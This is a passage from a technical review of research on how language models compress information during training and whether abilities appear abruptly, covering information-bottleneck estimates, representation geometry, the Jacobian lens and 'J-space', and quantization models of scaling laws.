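This is causal evidence that attention between linked words matters for learning grammar. It doesn't isolate the role of specialised heads, because the penalty applies to any strong attention between those words and may also have deprived the model of information it needed. The second result is a reason for caution about Wissner-Gross's plan to inject structure early, since constantly encouraging a useful structure damaged the final model. Injecting the structure once and then leaving it alone might work better.

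### The dispute over whether networks compress

Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015 that deep networks learn in two phases. The layers first gain information about the target, then discard information about the input that does not help predict the target, and so approach the information bottleneck's limit. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small feed-forward networks in 2017. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the second phase depended on the networks' activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output.

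The problem is how to measure information. If a neuron responds at least slightly differently to every input, its exact output identifies the input completely, so researchers sort outputs into bins to get a useful number. Suppose a neuron's output is tanh(wx), which lies between −1 and 1, and its input x follows a standard normal distribution. With ten equal bins, the output carries 1.25 bits about x when w is 0.1, 3.29 bits when w is 1, and 1.60 bits when w is 10. As the weight grows during training, the measured information therefore rises and then falls. It falls because a large weight pushes most outputs into the two end bins. The function is still reversible, so the exact output still identifies x, and the drop comes only from the limited resolution of the bins.

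A ReLU neuron has no upper limit on its output, so growing weights do not squeeze its outputs into a top bin. Saxe and colleagues found that networks of ReLU neurons generally lacked the compression phase. According to Conklin and colleagues, later work by Goldfeld and others also showed that networks do not necessarily need compression to generalise. Neither side of the dispute had studied large language models.

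### What language models retain about their input

Conklin and colleagues needed an estimate of information that was cheap enough for models with billions of parameters. It works as follows:

1. Scale each token's vector of activity to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Pick 100 random directions and share each vector out among them, with larger shares for the directions closest to it.
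3. Average the shares over all tokens and compute the entropy of the result, which is high if the vectors point in many different directions.
4. Repeat the calculation separately for each input token, such as every occurrence of "cat", and average these entropies in proportion to how common each token is.
5. Subtract the second result from the first, and average over the layers.

The difference measures how much information a vector's direction carries about the input. For instance, if all the vectors together spread evenly over four directions, their entropy is 2 bits. If the vectors for each token spread evenly over only two, the entropy for that token is 1 bit, so the representation carries 1 bit about the token. Conklin and colleagues estimated information about the target in the same way, using the tokens that follow instead of the preceding ones, and divided it by the information about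 the input. A ratio of 1 would mean that a representation contains no information about the input that is irrelevant to what follows.

OLMo2 7B's information about its input and its information about the target at first rose together. As the loss flattened, its information about the input began to fall, which moved the ratio towards 1. The same two phases appeared in the 32-billion-parameter version, in a test with half as many reference directions, and in tests on two other collections of text.

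Scaling the vectors to length 1 removes the most obvious version of Saxe's objection, since activity that merely grows larger no longer changes the estimate. But a related problem could remain if a few directions come to dominate every vector. The vectors would then all point in similar directions, and the measured information would fall even if smaller components still distinguished the inputs.

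Conklin and colleagues describe the finished models as optimally compressed, which is a stronger claim than their measurement supports. They could not compute the true bottleneck limit for vocabularies much above 50,000 tokens. They instead used the rule that a representation cannot contain more information about the target than about the input, which generally gives a looser limit. The second phase also changes when the estimate includes more context. For single tokens, the model discarded input information and kept its target information, but for sequences of three or four tokens it lost both. Conklin and colleagues think this is because longer stretches of text before and after a given point are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

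Five of the models whose training they followed allow a rough test of whether more training data per parameter drives this kind of compression.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compressed |
| OLMo2 7B | 570 | Compressed |
| OLMo2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillated and drifted away from the limit |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Compressed somewhat but did not approach the limit |

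The last two models had the most training data per parameter, yet they compressed least, apart from Pythia 6.9B, which Conklin and colleagues consider undertrained. This fits poorly with the idea that packing more data into each parameter forces representations to simplify. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity, but five models with different data and training methods cannot establish that.

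Among 47 finished open models, the ratio of target to input information, which measures how efficiently a model compresses, had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The ratio did not predict performance on a test of following precise instructions (correlation 0.07). What information a model retained predicted average benchmark performance better than how efficiently it retained it, since the amount of information its representations held about which of two answers people prefer had a correlation of 0.76.

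### Collapse, expansion and compression

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied Othello) measured how many directions a model's representations use, regardless of what information those directions carry. They ran 15,000 web texts through successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models and recorded the final layer's activity at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one.

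Their first measure is effective rank, which Mehendale and Chopra applied to weights and which here applies to activity. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If one of four directions has 70% of the variance and the other three have 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6. The second measure is the exponent α in a power law, where the variance along the i-th strongest direction is proportional to i^−α. The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first when α is 1, and about a third when α is 0.5. A rising α means variance is becoming concentrated in fewer directions.

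Three phases followed one another in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters:

- **Collapse.** While the learning rate was still ramping up, the effective rank fell quickly. After about 5 billion tokens, OLMo-2 7B answered most prompts with loops such as "very large, very large".
- **Expansion.** The effective rank then grew two- to threefold.
- **Compression.** Finally the effective rank declined and variance gathered along the strongest directions.

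The training loss fell almost steadily throughout.

Li and colleagues linked the phases to what Pythia models had learned. They compared a model's answer probabilities with those from a simple lookup, which finds the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that also appears in the training data and counts what followed it there. In about 89% of cases that stretch was at most five tokens long. Agreement with the lookup rose during expansion and peaked near its end, which suggests that the models were learning short, common phrases. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved through both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, stayed low and then rose suddenly, mostly during compression.

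Of these measurements, the TriviaQA result comes closest to the compression argument's prediction. Li and colleagues attribute it to the longer context that TriviaQA requires. The test format could also explain it, because a model has to write its own TriviaQA answer, and strict scoring of written answers can make steady progress look like a jump. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. They also had only one training run of each model, so they could not check whether the rise in accuracy and the start of compression shift together from seed to seed.

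Another of their experiments counts against the idea that knowledge condenses into a few concepts. OLMo-2 7B answered 97.0% of SciQ questions correctly. When the researchers kept only the ten strongest directions in its representations, accuracy fell to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was still 96.6%. Variance had concentrated in a few directions, but the information the model needed to answer the questions was spread across many weaker ones.

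To see where the phases come from, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear model trained on the same kind of loss. It went through all three phases when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. If either condition was missing, the representations only expanded and then levelled off. The model separated the common classes first. When the rare ones began to separate, it had no unused dimensions left and reused the strongest ones. A shortage of dimensions therefore produces compression in this model, which gives the compression argument some support. But the number of dimensions stays fixed, and the phases come from the order in which gradient descent learns the classes.

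After pretraining, developers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further by rewarding answers that a program could check. Its effective rank fell steadily during this training, indicating compression. The further-trained model solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when each model had 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when each had 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training strengthened solutions the model could already find and reduced the variety of solutions it tried.

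The two ways of measuring compression can give different results. Li and colleagues report a compression phase across the Pythia models, whereas Conklin and colleagues found that the representations of Pythia 6.9B were still expanding late in training. Both findings can be right, because variance can concentrate in a few directions while the representation as a whole carries increasing information about the input. A claim that a model "compresses" during training therefore needs to specify the measure.

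### Does the compression phase begin abruptly?

Neither study shows compression starting abruptly. Conklin and colleagues describe most of pretraining as a slow compression that begins as the loss gradually flattens. Li and colleagues contrast their phases with a smooth progression, but the boundary between expansion and compression is a maximum in the effective rank. If a curve is smooth at its maximum, its slope there is zero, so the decline starts slowly and speeds up. The equations of their small model produce such turning points without a discontinuity.

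Both groups could still have missed a brief jump. If 150 checkpoints were spread evenly over a run of 4 trillion tokens, they would be 27 billion tokens apart, about ten times the width of the window in which induction heads form. Researchers would need to save checkpoints more often around the turning point, then check whether the turn becomes sharper in larger models.

The order of events is also a problem for the compression argument. If OLMo-2 7B forms induction heads at about the same point as the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, it does so in roughly the first 0.1% of its training, long before the slow compression that takes up most of the run. In BERT, too, grammatical ability improved abruptly after complexity had risen. The only rapid loss of complexity in OLMo and Pythia is the initial collapse. It coincides with a learning-rate schedule that developers choose, and it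 leaves a model that can barely write.

### Stages of development and the local learning coefficient

Representations show how a model handles its input, but the compression argument also concerns the weights. The local learning coefficient applies singular learning theory's measure of complexity, λ, to whatever weights a network has at a given point in training. To estimate it, researchers let the weights wander at random close to their current values and record how much the loss rises on average:

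λ ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the current weights),

where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples and an average rise of 0.002 nats, the estimate is about 145. A narrow valley gives a high estimate, because small changes to the weights do a lot of damage.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, treats the study of how models learn as a separate research programme called developmental interpretability. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient to study how a two-layer transformer learned from ordinary text. They divided its training into stages, with boundaries where the estimated coefficient levelled off. The stages matched changes in what the model could do. It first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then learned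 longer common phrases, then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and then formed induction heads.

The coefficient rose over most of these stages, so the weights became more complex as the model gained structure. This is the trade-off in the theory's free energy, where more data justify a more complex solution with a lower loss. DeMoss and colleagues found the opposite in small networks, whose compressed size fell when they grokked. The difference may come from the data. A network that groks replaces a memorised table with a short rule, whereas a language model trained on new text at every step has no such table to replace and keeps learning further regularities.

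Each boundary between stages is a point where the estimate temporarily levels off, not a jump. The changes happen gradually between boundaries. The estimates depend on how far the procedure lets the weights move and on its other settings, so they are more useful for comparing points in one run than for comparing different models.

### Word statistics in a small transformer

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Hong and Hong claim to have found a transition in a much smaller model from its output alone. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, using five seeds. At successive points in training, they generated 30,000 characters of text and checked which words occurred in the plays. Between steps 230 and 250, several statistics changed together while the loss fell smoothly.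 Over the same period, the average length of the words that occurred in the plays rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters.

Hong and Hong cut the generated text into windows of 21 words and count the correct words in each. Their main order parameter is the variance of this count divided by its mean, which equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, the distribution that describes rare, independent events. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from near 1 to well below 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose from below 1 to near 1. They interpret this swap as a reorganisation of the model.

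A steady improvement in spelling would produce the same swap. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window then follows a binomial distribution, for which the ratio is 1 − p, while the ratio for incorrect words is p. As p rises from 10% to 80%, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.8 for incorrect words. The two measures are also not independent evidence, because the two counts in each window always add up to 21.

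Hong and Hong also found that the variety of incorrect words peaked near step 250, which they compare to a system crossing an energy barrier. But variety is low when a model produces mostly single letters, and low again when it spells most words correctly, so it has to peak in between. The ratio for correct words also briefly returned towards 1 during the transition, which steady improvement doesn't explain. By default, however, the model always wrote its top-ranked character, so a small shift in probabilities could change much of the text at once.

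Hong and Hong acknowledge that they measured nothing inside the model. They used one architecture and one small collection of text. They propose examining attention patterns and hidden activity next, and testing whether the change is sharper in larger models.

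## Measurements inside finished models, layer by layer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) examines how activity differs between the layers of a finished model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wissner-Gross draws his most vivid evidence from this study. He writes in *How to Compress AI Timelines* that the early layers are vapour and that a third of the way in "everything snaps", leaving a few dozen droplets of nameable thought.

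### How the Jacobian lens works

At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues wanted a similar translation for earlier layers. Their method, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. It works as follows:

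1. Run the model on a text and pick a layer. Compute how a tiny change in each number at that layer would alter each number at the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones.
2. Average these slopes over token positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix per layer.
3. To read the activity at a given layer and token, multiply it by that layer's averaged matrix, then apply the model's usual output step. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activity tends to make the model produce, now or later.

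The lens averages slopes across texts, so it can miss a direction whose effects cancel out. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of "orange" by 3 units per unit of push in one text and by 1 in another. The average slope is 2, so the lens links that direction to "orange". If a different direction raises the score by 4 in one text and lowers it by 4 in the other, the average is zero and the lens doesn't link it to "orange".

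In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" at later layers, and the rest of "crookedly" in the final layers. The model output only the copied sentence.

A model's unspoken thoughts must be in its activity, because only the activity differs between a prompt about oranges and one about arithmetic. The averaged matrix of derivatives is the same for every prompt, and it provides a way to interpret the activity. This contradicts Wissner-Gross's conclusion that the thoughts are in the derivatives and not in the activity.

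### The J-space

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small push in this direction raises the token's score fastest, on average across contexts. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough token directions can usually reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding only a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

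A large enough set of random directions will partly fit any pattern of activity by chance. For example, the 25 best-matching directions out of 100,000 random ones in 4,096 dimensions would account for roughly 8% of the variance in a random pattern. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted word directions as active only as long as each additional one improved the fit more than a random direction would. The median count in the middle layers was about 25. Together, the active directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

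This small share has a large effect on some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part, which accounts for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the J-space part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap using the remainder. Removing the ten strongest word directions over a wide band of layers cut accuracy on two-step reasoning questions almost to zero.

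The same removal hardly affected scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Du and colleagues found a threshold in training loss. Sonnet 4.5 is much larger and newer than the models they studied, but the result suggests that a model can do well on one of the tests best known for a sudden rise in scores without relying much on the J-space.

The "few dozen droplets" represent fewer than a few dozen separate thoughts, because several active directions can express one idea. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared in the lens anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only a few, including words it had not reached yet.

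### The change a third of the way through

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth, from 0 to 100. At around layer 38, the lens scores became concentrated on a few words, the same word tended to have the highest score from one token to the next, and the number of active word directions rose from near zero towards its plateau. At around layer 92, the lens began to show mainly the next token.

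They caution that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that measuring only a sample of the layers makes it look sharper than it is. Neighbouring samples are about 4% of the model's depth apart, so a change spread over that distance would look like a single step.

The lens itself may also fail in early layers, because a change there has to pass through many more layers before it reaches the output, and a single averaged matrix may describe that path badly. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether early layers lack nameable content or hold it in a form the lens cannot read.

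In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the method favours coherent features, which act like the fastest-growing disturbances in a dynamical system. When they changed a task in ways that altered this coherence, the lens's response changed as they predicted. Part of the onset at layer 38 could therefore come from later layers amplifying certain directions more consistently, and not from new content. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether these features form a workspace like the one some neuroscientists propose for the brain.

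Some of the measurements also conflict with condensation, in which spread-out states gather into a few. In Sonnet 4.5, the word directions lie close to a small subspace in the early layers, then spread out at the onset until they span most of the residual stream. The number of active directions rises at the same point. Lens scores do concentrate on a few words, which resembles condensation, but most of the variance in the model's activity stays outside the J-space throughout.

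### Mixing two countries in one word

The best evidence that something changes near layer 38 comes from a test that does not depend on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country's name, the list of numbers that enters the first layer, with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α) × country B + α × country A,

and raised α from 0 to 1. They used sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixture. At each layer, they measured how far the activity had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. This share is 0 at one end and 1 at the other by construction.

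In early layers, the share followed the mixture smoothly. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them at a threshold value of α. Gurnee and colleagues measured the sharpness of the switch by how much α had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. The required change fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The switch sharpened in somewhat earlier layers for the part of the activity along the two countries' word directions than for the part outside the J-space.

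They also looked at the value of α where each pair was most ambiguous on average. In early layers, the shares for individual sentences clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, most of the J-space shares were close to 0 or 1, while many of the shares outside the J-space were still near 0.5. In somewhat deeper layers, the shares inside and outside the J-space both had two peaks.

The activity responds abruptly to the mixture, but that response develops over about a fifth of the model's depth. Gradual steps can produce a sharp switch. For example, if each layer squares the odds in favour of country A, odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4 after one layer.

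| Layers passed | Change in α that takes the share from 10% to 90% | Share when α is 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 99.8% |

Every layer in this example does the same thing, and none marks a transition. Small differences between sentences also grow into two peaks, because a share of 45% falls to 0.2% while a share of 55% rises to 99.8%. In Sonnet 4.5, unlike in the example, most of the sharpening happens within one band of layers, so those layers probably do have a special role. But the measurements show a gradual build-up through that band, whereas the essay describes a snap.

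### What would show all-or-none entry

Wissner-Gross identifies the change with "ignition", a term from global workspace theory. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Anthropic invited Dehaene and Naccache to comment on the study.

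In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache describe ignition as a sudden, self-amplifying burst of activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness can produce a strong response on some trials and a weak one on others. They call the J-space a landmark finding but write that "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated."

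Three tests have been proposed. Researchers could show a model the same image at different contrasts and check whether the J-space switches on at a threshold while earlier layers respond steadily. They could present a stimulus exactly at that threshold many times and check whether the responses cluster around two peaks. They could also ask the model to hold two concepts at once and see whether one interferes with the other.

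Gurnee and colleagues added the country experiment after Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft. It meets part of the request, since early layers track the evidence and later layers settle on one country. But α changes the balance between two countries, and one or the other is always present. The contrast test would vary the strength of a single stimulus from absent to clear, which comes closer to testing what enters the workspace at all.

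The two peaks also have a different source from those in the brain. A person can respond differently to the same faint image on two occasions. In a language model, the prompt and the weights determine the activity at the mixed word, so repeating a trial should give the same result. The model's peaks came from comparing different sentences, some of which favour one country slightly more than others do. Activity outside the J-space eventually had two peaks as well, so they are not unique to the proposed workspace.

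The results for interference are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on both citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one topic appeared in the lens, the other also appeared 46% of the time, close to the 53% in a control that compared separate prompts. When they replaced one topic with an arithmetic problem, the overlap was only 9%, against 29% in the control. The answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when there was no second topic.

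Dehaene and Naccache think these additions suggest limited capacity, but are unsure whether the limits resemble human ones. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether competition for the J-space matches the sharp ignition seen in brains.

### Why the layer results do not test compression

In these experiments, Gurnee and colleagues varied the layer they examined and the mixture they fed in, while the model's size, training data and loss stayed the same. A change between layers 21 and 42 of one model can't show what would have happened if developers had compressed the training data more or less, in any of this report's senses of "compression".

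The experiments did not measure how much information each layer lost, so they do not show that changes with depth reflect increasing compression. The changes might reflect it, because the activity for a whole text can only lose information about that text as it passes from layer to layer. But each layer adds to the residual stream and need not erase what is already there.

In Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives another plausible reason for a model to form separate, nameable concepts. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the text will need the sport. Many later circuits might use that fact, and other players' names should lead to the same concept. It is therefore efficient for every circuit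 to use one consistent direction for basketball, much as programmers agree on a shared interface between parts of a program.

Nanda's account resembles Eisenstat's theory of condensation, in which separate parts make information easier to fetch without making the total any shorter. It would also explain why the directions line up with words, since some of the circuits that use a concept have to output it as words. The account is an argument from first principles, and neither Nanda nor Gurnee and colleagues tested it against the compression explanation.

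### Open models and comparisons across size

Nanda reports that he replicated the study's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful, if imperfect, access to it. The essay also relies on details of the memory's structure, including the onset layer and the count of active directions. Nanda is less convinced that all of these details are right, and suspects that some may not carry over to other models.

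*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* applies the lens to language, vision and video models and reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. If so, the directions are not unique to Anthropic's models. But agreement between finished models doesn't show how suddenly any of them acquired the directions.

Gurnee and colleagues ran some of their tests on three Claude models of different sizes. When they told a model to think about something while copying a sentence, the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. Three models are too few to reveal a threshold. They also found a working J-space in a model that had finished pretraining but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. They say they do not know how early in pretraining it forms, whether it forms gradually or abruptly, or how it changes with model size.

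*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to answering these questions, though it does not use the lens. It describes regions in which small changes to a model's activity hardly affect its output, separated by boundaries where the output changes quickly. Prompts with similar meanings tend to fall in the same region. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel with their country experiment, where the activity stays near one of two values and switches between them.

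Janiak and colleagues report that the regions emerge during training and become better defined with more training or a larger model. Physicists would look for sharper boundaries in larger models as a sign of a phase transition. However, the extra layers that larger models usually have could also explain the sharpening, since the odds-squaring example shows that repeated amplification sharpens a boundary. Comparing models of equal depth but different widths would help separate these explanations. The regions become better defined gradually during training, with no sign of a sudden start, although a brief jump could come before the gradual change.

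Researchers could test the essay's claim directly by applying the lens to saved checkpoints of open models at several sizes. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough for the lens to outperform two older methods, so the work should be manageable. Researchers could record the loss, the number of active word directions and the sharpness of the switch between countries at closely spaced checkpoints. If compression, in the sense of fewer bits per token, drives the change, models of different sizes should develop the structure at about the same loss on the same text.

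## Smooth averages and the record of frontier models

In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to over 400 models, the loss falls smoothly, with no threshold, as models grow and train on more text. The loss is a code length, so a lower loss means better compression. Its smooth fall doesn't rule out sudden changes as compression improves, because the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and an average can be smooth even if every part of it jumps.

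### How small jumps add up

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a model on this idea. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Networks learn the skills in order of how often they help to predict text. The frequency of use follows a power law, so the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions

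pₖ = k^−(1+a) / ζ(1+a),

where a is a positive constant and ζ(1+a) is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If a prediction costs Δ extra bits while the skill it needs is missing, a network with the first n skills has a removable loss of

Δ × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ Δ n^−a / [a ζ(1+a)].

With a = 0.1, the most useful skill helps with 9.4% of predictions and the thousandth with one in 21,000. Having ten times as many skills cuts the removable loss by about 21% (a factor of 10^−0.1, or 0.79). Halving it takes about a thousand times as many skills.

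| Skills learned | Removable loss, relative to 1,000 skills | Share of it that one more skill removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.00001% |

If the removable loss at 1,000 skills is 1 nat, the next skill lowers it by 0.0001 nats. The final loss typically varies by 0.008 nats between seeds, so this step is far too small to see in a loss curve. But on the few predictions that need the new skill, all of the extra loss disappears at once.

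To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills learned is proportional to model size N, and the removable loss falls as N^−a. They also assume that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. Rare skills reach that minimum later, so the removable loss falls a little more slowly with the amount of data D, as D^(−a/(1+a)). With a = 0.1, ten times as much data brings 8.1 times as many skills and cuts the removable loss by 19%.

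Two-part codes could explain such a minimum. If a rule takes 1,000 bits to state and saves 2 bits per use, the savings equal the rule's length after 500 uses. With a = 0.1, the thousandth skill reaches 500 uses after about 10 million tokens and the ten-thousandth after about 130 million. Compression could therefore determine when each skill becomes worth learning, but each skill would have its own threshold, and these would span many orders of magnitude.

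### The evidence for discrete skills

Michaud and colleagues first tried the model on artificial data that meets its assumptions. A network received 100 random bits and had to report whether three particular bits contained an odd number of 1s. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three bits, and additional input bits showed which version applied. The frequencies of the versions followed a power law with a = 0.4. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all versions fell roughly as the theory predicts. The result confirms only that the mechanism can work on data designed for it.

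Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The average loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, across the six smaller models. The largest model did not fit the trend. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They propose that most tokens depend on several skills, by analogy with genetics, where some traits depend on one gene and others on many.

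That interpretation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. The sharp drops are also uncertain because Michaud and colleagues trained one model of each size, and they acknowledge that averaging over several seeds might turn an apparent drop into a smooth curve. In experiments with many seeds, success rates often rose gradually.

To find the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped them by gradient, the direction in which training on a token would push the model's weights. Two tokens with similar gradients probably rely on similar parts of the network. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one consisting of numbers that continued a sequence. Most groups contained a single repeated token, though usually in contexts where it followed for the same reason.

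If groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The two values agree within that uncertainty, but the test is weak because they have different implications. Ten times as many skills would cut the removable loss by 42% if the slope were −1.24, and by 17% if it were −1.08. Also, a clustering algorithm set to find 400 groups will find 400 whether or not the model's knowledge comes in separate pieces.

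In the original paper, Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest, and concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also treated the skills as independent, although some skills may require others. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Michaud and others reported in 2025 that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that the groups they find often do not correspond to skills a person would recognise.

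More recent measurements still suggest that averages hide some real jumps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the mean had obscured. Baherwani and colleagues also found jumps on single prompts, at different steps for different prompts. Both results support the claim that models learn some things suddenly, which is weaker than the quantization model's claim.

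### Other explanations of smooth scaling

An older explanation, which Michaud and colleagues attribute to Sharma and Kaplan, treats a network as an approximation to a smooth function and doesn't assume discrete skills. Suppose the inputs fill a space of d dimensions and the network divides it into N small regions. The width of a region shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the error in a region is proportional to the square of its width, the total error falls as N^(−2/d), and an exponent of 0.083 would correspond to 24 dimensions. The loss then falls as a power law because the approximation improves gradually in every region.

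*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines the two explanations. The structure of the data determines whether the loss is limited by the number of discrete pieces a network has learned or by how finely it can approximate a continuous distribution. The quantization model is one limiting case. Even in that case, the theory suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, not one at a time.

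*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of discrete skills but questions when they are learned. It finds that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. In its alternative, the Domino model, a network learns skills one after another, and the loss falls with the same exponent for size and for steps, which seems closer to published measurements. Neither model predicts a power-law improvement with size if the use of the kth most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k.

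*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to the practical problem of training a language model repeatedly on limited text. Repeating the text adds no examples of new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. This application does not show that skills are discrete, since a smooth theory could also make the benefits of model size and data depend on each other.

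Theories with and without sudden jumps in learning both predict a power law in the average loss, so finding one does not show whether learning is sudden. The evidence has to come from the individual losses that make up the average.

### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

A test score measures a much smaller part of what a model has learned than its average loss does. In the quantization model, a score rises sharply if the test depends on a single skill or on skills that are close together in the order of learning, and gradually if the skills are far apart. Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent only if it could not have been predicted from smaller models, so successful forecasts are evidence against emergence.

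Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from a study by Gadre and colleagues to see whether each score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tests (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, reversed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose in an S-shape.

Only the last of these groups, which they call breakthrough scaling, resembles emergence, so the 61% figure for tests that did not scale simply is not an estimate of how many abilities appear suddenly. Some irregular results also came from how the experiments were set up. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores reversed direction in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ,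 a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, Lourie and colleagues found that one training collection looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The compression argument therefore needs to specify the text, because "the same code length" has no fixed meaning without it.

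Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, obtained better forecasts by leaving out the loss. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the score Q directly from training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α.

This has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' formula for all-or-nothing scoring, with compute in place of model size. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a fit to smaller runs predicted scores on 12 tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, the set of math word problems.

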